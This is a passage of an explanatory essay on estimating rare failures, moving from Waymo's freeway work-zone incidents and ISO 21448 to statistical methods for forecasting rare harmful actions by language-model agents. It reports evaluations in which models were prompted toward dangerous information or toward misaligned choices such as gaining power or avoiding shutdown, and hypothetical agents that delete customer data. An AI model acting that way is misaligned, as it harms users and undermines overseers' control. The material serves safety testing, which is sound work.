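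Alternatively, the June software may have worked, but not every time. The fleet had 13 incidents in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. In between, Waymo expanded its service area in California and started using freeways in Austin, so its cars probably drove many more freeway miles. The number of incidents per mile could have fallen considerably even though the total stayed about the same. Freeway mileage for both periods would help settle this, but even if the rate improved greatly, construction workers still faced about as many intrusions as before.

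### Koopman's two tails

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that finding and fixing surprises on the road may never make a car safe enough. Whether it does depends on how the risk is spread across different kinds of surprise.

The table below compares two hypothetical worlds where a car meets one dangerous surprise per million miles. The risk is split equally among 100 kinds of hazard in the first world and 100,000 kinds in the second.

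| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Some surprise occurs once in | 1 million miles | 1 million miles |
| Miles needed to find 50 kinds | 69 million | 50 million |
| After fixing those 50, a surprise occurs once in | 2 million miles | 1,000,500 miles |
| Miles needed to find half of all kinds | 69 million | 69 billion |

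Fixing 50 kinds of hazard halves the risk if there are 100 kinds, but reduces it by only one part in 2,000 if there are 100,000. With 100,000 kinds, developers will find the first 50 sooner because nearly every surprise is new, so they will seem to be making faster progress. At 4 million miles a week, they would need more than 300 years to find half of the 100,000 kinds.

A developer can get some idea of which world it is in by checking how often surprises repeat. If nobody fixes anything, the first world's cars will have had about 19 repeats by the time they have shown 50 kinds of surprise. In the second world, there will almost certainly be no repeats by that point. The Good–Turing estimate uses the same information.

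By that test, Waymo's record looks encouraging, because school buses, floods and closed lanes came up repeatedly, as they would if the list of hazards were short. But the count depends on what qualifies as one kind of hazard. For Koopman's purpose, hazards are of one kind if a single fix removes them all. If signs, cones and patrol vehicles each need their own fix, closed freeway lanes are at least three kinds, and possibly many more. Better generalisation would shorten the tail, because one fix would cover many versions of a hazard. This is probably the strongest reason to hope that the second world is too pessimistic, but the freeway incidents are some evidence against relying on such generalisation.

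Liu and Feng attribute the difficulty to the rarity of critical events, not to the shape of the tail. In their curse of rarity theorem, the amount of data a learner needs depends on the total share of critical events, which is the same in both columns. In their view, developers need a way to make critical events common in training and testing, whatever their kind.

One argument is about rarity, which determines how far a car must drive before it meets a dangerous event, and the other is about the shape of the tail, which determines how much that event reveals about the next one. Liu and Feng's approach works well where a simulator can generate the hazards, because making an event 10,000 times more frequent is as easy for the hundredth kind of event as for the first. But someone must first put the ingredients of each kind into the simulator, which is the hard part when there are 100,000 kinds.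 Road closures are a familiar kind of hazard, so Liu and Feng probably have the better diagnosis there, which is that the cars needed far more practice with ambiguous closures than ordinary driving provides.

### Sorting scenarios: ISO 21448

A car can be dangerous with every part working as designed. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with this kind of risk, which it calls the safety of the intended functionality. It covers hazards that arise because a sensor or an algorithm has limits, or because people misuse the system. (A broken sensor or a crashed computer falls under a different standard, ISO 26262.)

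The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous. The examples here apply those categories to Waymo and do not come from the standard.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | stopping for an ordinary red light | freeway closures, after April 2026 |
| **Unknown** | an odd vehicle that the car happens to handle well | stopped school buses, just after the August 2025 release |

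Developers first reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting its use, then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Next, they look for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and road driving, and treat any they find the same way. The standard requires them to argue that the risk from the remaining unknown hazards is low enough, but not to show that none are left, which would be impossible on a public road.

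Koopman's second world shows how weak that argument can be. There, moving 50 scenarios out of the unknown group leaves practically all of that group's risk in place.

Waymo's history complicates the sorting in two ways. First, a software release can make a scenario hazardous that the car used to handle well, so the classification applies to a particular version of the software. Second, closures had been in the known hazardous group for half a year when the November incidents happened, but Waymo still lacked a measure that kept its cars out of closed lanes.

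### Staying away, asking for help and stopping

Three measures can limit the harm from hazards that a policy handles badly, and Waymo used all of them.

The quickest response is to narrow the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the company allows a car to drive itself. Waymo did this within hours of the San Antonio flood. It requires no new driving skill, but someone has to predict where the hazard will be. A map can mark a road that often floods, and a schedule can list planned roadworks, but neither includes a blocked drain or a police roadblock. The partial restriction of 6 November still allowed three more entries within three days. Barring the cars from freeways altogether removed the exposure, but trips take longer and move to city streets, where crashes per mile are generally more frequent.

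According to GSMinfo, San Francisco officials now set their own limits on robotaxis, using virtual boundaries to keep them away from large events. The officials think the cars work well in normal conditions but fail in unusual ones.

Remote assistance covers situations that nobody predicted, because a person can interpret a scene that the software cannot. But the car has to detect that it needs help, and it may drive between two cones without detecting a problem or requesting help. The person may also answer wrongly, as in the January school-bus case, and a power cut can lead to more requests than the staff can answer.

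The car's last resort is to stop in what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", a state in which it is unlikely to cause harm. A parked car with its hazard lights on usually meets this standard on a quiet street. It may not on a freeway or in front of a fire engine, and a car that stops in rising water can still float away. Choosing a safe place to stop therefore requires interpreting the scene, but the car is stopping because its software can't interpret the scene well enough. Stopping also protects the car's passengers more reliably than it protects other people. One stopped car delays others only a little, but sixty that stop together can obstruct a city's emergency services.

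These measures still help with open-ended events because they don't require anyone to identify the event. "If unsure, slow down and pull over" works even for hazards that no engineer has imagined, provided that the car estimates its own uncertainty reasonably well. The San Antonio car was uncertain about the water, but it needed a rule that would make it stop when uncertain.

### No injuries, and a ban

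Waymo defends its freeway record by pointing to the lack of injuries and collisions. It told CBS News there were none in the encounters on US 101, and it reported none from any of the 11 closed-lane incidents. In a statement quoted by Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, the company called recalls a standard part of improving its technology and cited its crash data. It made a similar argument about school buses, saying its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. The argument has some merit, because a car that enters a closed lane and then steers around the workers is much less dangerous than a drunk driver who enters the same lane.

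California's regulator based its order on potential harm, calling the driverless freeway operation an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly entered active work zones with people and equipment in them. It also noted that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrections. Passengers have also had frightening rides. In May, a couple was in a Waymo car that drove through a freeway construction zone while police chased it.

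The absence of injuries is weak evidence of safety. With no injuries in eleven entries, the risk of injury per entry could still be as high as 24 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The true risk is probably well below that, but eleven entries are too few to establish it, and entries into the same closure provide less evidence than independent ones. Even if the risk were only 2 per cent, a fleet with 11 entries every 40 days would injure someone about every six months.

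Waymo's low overall crash rate is not an argument against the freeway ban either, because it comes overwhelmingly from city streets, where the cars can still drive. The stronger objection is that some passengers will travel with human drivers instead, who may be more dangerous on the same freeway. Waymo has not yet driven enough freeway miles for a reliable comparison. The regulator had good reason to ask for evidence before the next attempt, because two rounds of restrictions and a software update had failed to keep the cars away from road workers. Its order will stay in force until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

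## Language-model agents: estimating actions too rare to observe

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by writing commands and reading the results. Waymo's cars need a few weeks to encounter a hazard that occurs once every 10 million miles, but a software company can start millions of agent runs in a day. If an agent deletes a customer's files in one run out of 10 million, then 100 million runs will contain about ten deletions, but a test of 100,000 runs has only a 1 per cent chance of containing one.

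### Why the same task can end differently

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. In Markov decision process terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is a stochastic policy. Each drawn token becomes part of the text, so one unusual draw changes the probabilities of every later token.

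*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents doing office work in web applications, traces large differences between runs to a few decision points, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed step. Results varied most on tasks that involved several applications.

Estimates of how common such differences are vary between repeated tests. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one model attempted 87 tasks five times each and passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. Results were more consistent in *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests models on particle-physics software. There, 231 of 280 combinations of model and task gave the same result in all five runs. Results can vary even when developers set the "temperature" to 0, which makes the program take the most probable token every time. *WatchPoint* (2026) ran 980 web-development tasks twice at that setting,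 and 113 passed in one run but failed in the other. Small numerical differences between runs on shared servers are a likely cause.

None of these tests has enough runs to measure the probabilities that matter here. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gave coding agents the same task 52 times for each pairing it compared, which is unusually thorough. But 52 runs without a particular failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 5.6 per cent. Using the same calculation as the Michigan tests, measuring a rate of 10⁻⁷ to within 30 per cent would take about 300 million runs.

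### Two reasons for an action to be rare

Suppose D(x) is the probability that a user gives the agent prompt x, and p(x) is the probability that the agent then takes the harmful action. The overall probability is

Σ D(x) × p(x)

An agent's failure can be rare because the agent seldom samples it (sampling rarity) or because the situation that triggers it seldom arises (situation rarity), and the two need different tests. For example, one agent might delete files with a probability of 10⁻⁷ whatever the prompt, while another might delete them every time it gets a certain prompt, which one user in 10 million sends, and never otherwise. Both have the same overall rate, but a billion runs on one ordinary prompt would produce about 100 deletions by the first agent and none by the second. Real failures usually involve both kinds of rarity.

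Researchers can study how rare situations are, separately from the randomness of sampling, by removing chance from the model's choice of tokens. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) always takes the most probable token and draws the inputs at random from a specified distribution. It then estimates the probability that an input makes a particular token the most probable one, for cases where this probability is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

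### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the elicitation probability p(x), the probability that prompt x produces a given behaviour. They can often compute it without waiting for the behaviour to occur. If the behaviour is a specific sentence, they multiply the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, which works even when the result is one in a trillion. If the behaviour can take many forms, they sample many outputs per prompt and count how often it appears.

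Most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probability p(x). Jones and colleagues therefore forecast Q(n), the value of p(x) that only one prompt in n exceeds. This is roughly the highest p(x) to expect in a deployment with n prompts.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three families of distributions, whatever the original values looked like. Jones and colleagues assume the family called Gumbel, after converting each elicitation probability into a score:

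ψ = −ln(−ln p)

In a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises. If S(ψ) is that fraction, then ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative. The program fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n and converting back to probabilities gives

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k), where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a)

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln Q by the same factor. When Q is written as a power of ten, its exponent is multiplied by that factor too.

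For a calculation by hand, two points can stand in for the ten. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1 per cent begins at 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1 per cent at 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, so each further factor of ten should multiply it by 2/3:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% (observed) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% (observed) |
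| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% (forecast) |

No prompt in the test had more than a tiny chance of causing the behaviour, but the worst of a million prompts should cause it about once in 15 tries. This forecast is sensitive to its inputs. If the second observed exponent were 4.5 instead of 4, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts would fall from 1.7 to 0.3 per cent.

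A deployment can also be risky even when each prompt carries little risk. If the model gives one output per prompt, and the output for prompt xᵢ is bad with probability p(xᵢ), the chance of at least one bad output is 1 − Π(1 − p(xᵢ)). For 100,000 prompts with a probability of 10⁻⁵ each, this is 63 per cent.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models, mostly from 2024. In one set of experiments, they prompted the models for dangerous chemical or biological information. In another, they used 100,000 different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) to make the model an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine. They then gave it questions with two options, one of them misaligned, such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. They made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts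 and checked them against much larger sets. For comparison, they fitted a normal curve to all the scores, so that the many harmless prompts determined the shape of the tail.

The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Extreme value method | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, information requests | 1.7 | 2.4 |
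| Share of information requests above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one specified harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. Yet 72 per cent of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have missed by a factor of far more than 50. Larger tests reduced the average error from 2.0 with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. The extreme value method's forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the normal curve. A low forecast can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

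Most of these figures concern the probability of one specified answer or keyword. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 complete outputs for each of 10,000 prompts. The average error for the highest probability was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the behaviours were much more common, which left less room for error. The misaligned choices were answers to artificial questions, and a model might behave differently when it is free to act.

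The largest deployments in the experiments were about 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of prompts, but nobody has checked it at that scale. The line could bend if a different cause of failure becomes dominant. For example, if one prompt in 50,000 contains an unusual file format that makes the agent fail half the time, a test of 1,000 prompts would have a 98 per cent chance of missing that format. The ten highest scores would then contain no information about it.

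### Making the event common with an altered model

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often the model's own sampling leads to a rare event. It uses importance sampling, as the Michigan group did for traffic, but draws its samples from a second language model. This second model starts as a copy of the first and is trained until it produces the event often.

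The likelihood ratio of an output y with L tokens is

w(y) = Π p(y_k | earlier tokens)/q(y_k | earlier tokens)

where p is the original model and q the altered one. Suppose an agent deletes a database by writing three tokens, to which the original model gives probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.01. Their product is 10⁻⁷. If the altered model gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, it writes all three in 20 per cent of runs, and each such run has a weight of 10⁻⁷/0.2, or 5 × 10⁻⁷.

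The altered model can't learn from whether the event happened, because at first it never does. Yang and colleagues train it on a substitute that every output supplies. When the event is that a certain word appears, the substitute is the average log-probability of that word at each step, whether or not the program draws it. Training maximises

S(y) − λR(y)

where S is the substitute and R measures how far the altered model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. Without the penalty, the altered model would concentrate on a few easy ways of producing the word and neglect others that are more common in the original. With too large a penalty, the event would stay rare. The program therefore raises λ when the likelihood ratios become too unequal and lowers it when they are more even than necessary.

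This check covers only the outputs that appear, so it can miss a way the event could happen, just as the pendulum tests missed one direction the pendulum could fall.

### Why length makes the weights unstable

Each generated token multiplies the likelihood ratio by another factor. Suppose these factors are independent under the altered model, each with mean 1 and variance 0.1. The variance of the likelihood ratio after L tokens is then 1.1^L − 1, which is 1.6 for ten tokens, 116 for 50 and about 10⁴¹ for 1,000. For the variance to stay at 116 over 1,000 tokens, each factor's variance would have to be about 0.005.

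An agent's own commands and reasoning could cause this problem, because they can run to many thousands of tokens, while the longest outputs in Yang and colleagues' tests had 50. A long prompt does not, because it is fixed and adds no factors. Replies from websites or other programs should cancel out, as the tested car's behaviour did in Michigan, if those sites and programs respond in the same way to both models.

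### Tests with known answers

The tests used two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion), and covered 319 events with probabilities down to about 10⁻⁹. In 246 events, a particular token appeared in the continuation of a simple prompt such as "Once upon a time". Ten others required three tokens together, and in the remaining 63 a simple classifier rated the text as profane.

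To judge the estimates, the researchers needed the true probabilities. Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10 per cent by counting would have taken about 10¹¹ outputs. For single tokens, they instead generated ordinary outputs and added up the probability that the model gave the token at each step before its first appearance. The average of this sum over many outputs approaches the true probability, and every output contributes to it even if the token never appears. With about a million outputs, the standard error for the rarest tokens was around 1 per cent. This method requires knowing which token completes the event, so it would not work for most real failures. For the profanity events, the researchers had to count, and the standard error reached 18 per cent.

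After training, 128 outputs per estimate from the altered versions of GPT-2 were enough to place 95 per cent of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true probability, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. The next table shows how many outputs were needed for 95 per cent of estimates to fall within a factor of ten, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷.

| Model and output length | Altered model | Plain sampling |
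|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million |
| GPT-2, 30 tokens | 255 | 77 million |
| GPT-2, 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million |
| Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 1,445 | 135 million |

These counts leave out training, which for GPT-2 takes as much compute as generating about 46,000 ordinary outputs. With training included, the method was still about 1,750 times as efficient as plain sampling at ten tokens and 950 times as efficient at 50. For more common events, plain sampling was more efficient. For example, it was 59 times as efficient when the event was "the", "was" and "and" appearing in that order, which happens about once in 390 outputs.

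Other methods did worse on the rarest events. The cross-entropy method gave no measurable advantage over plain sampling at 50 tokens. Yang and colleagues also tried the approach of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which repeatedly cuts an output at a random point, rewrites the rest and favours versions with a better score. They allowed it 1.38 times the computing:

| Token | True probability | Altered model | Repeated rewriting |
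|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| atten | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| sembly | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

These results are strong evidence that the method works when the substitute closely matches the event. A token's log-probability is an almost ideal substitute for its appearance. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest using the delete command alone as the substitute, since the event cannot happen without it. In a preliminary test with words, errors grew as the substitute matched the event less closely.

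### Keeping the original model

If the developer later decides that another kind of output also counts as harmful, an altered model trained on the old definition may hardly ever produce it. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by sampling only from the original model. The program pauses at intervals, groups the unfinished outputs by how likely they seem to lead to the event, and continues more copies from the promising groups. It divides each group's probability among its copies, so the estimate stays unbiased. For example, if one unfinished output represents a thousandth of the probability and the program makes ten copies, each copy represents a ten-thousandth.

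In one test, the researchers lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, which made toxic stories about seven times as common. They then estimated the new frequency from the old samples. Two methods that steer sampling towards the original event gave estimates about 60 per cent too low, while the new method's errors were between 1 and 14 per cent.

Its advantage for a fixed definition is less certain. On a story prompt with a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, the best versions' estimates, averaged over 40 repetitions, came within about 4 per cent of that value. But single estimates varied by more than the probability, so an average of 40 could easily have been off by 25 per cent. The reference value is also uncertain because it is based on only about 13 toxic stories in a million. By the researchers' own measure, the best version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

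### Situations that nobody put in the test

The methods cover different parts of the sum Σ D(x) × p(x):

| Method | Sampling rarity | Situation rarity |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme value forecast | measured for each tested prompt | extrapolated to more prompts from the same source |
| Altered model | estimated for one fixed prompt | not covered |
| Weighted ensemble | estimated for one fixed prompt | not covered |
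| Random inputs, most probable token | removed | estimated for a specified distribution of inputs |

A developer could combine the first two by using importance sampling to measure p(x) for each prompt and then extrapolating across prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling to reduce the computation their measurements need. But training a separate altered Gemma-2 model for each of 1,000 prompts would take about a month on one graphics processor, even with outputs of only ten tokens.

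The combination would still depend on the choice of prompts. The extreme value forecast assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't. Users find new purposes for an agent, and people who want to misuse it change their requests when it refuses. If D(x) is zero for a kind of prompt in the test, neither extrapolating further nor estimating p(x) better for the other prompts can reveal its risk. The Michigan simulator had the same limitation with flooded roads.

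For an agent, the situation also includes everything it reads after the first prompt. An agent that books travel may, on its fortieth step, see an error message that no test website displayed. The developer can include such messages in tests only by recording or inventing them, as engineers did with jaywalkers and lane closures in traffic simulators.

Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability among real prompts after release and refitting the line as new prompts arrive. This would keep D(x) current and could give warning when a new kind of prompt starts to raise the risk. The warning can come only after users have begun sending such prompts, so it will be in time only if the first few don't trigger the failure.
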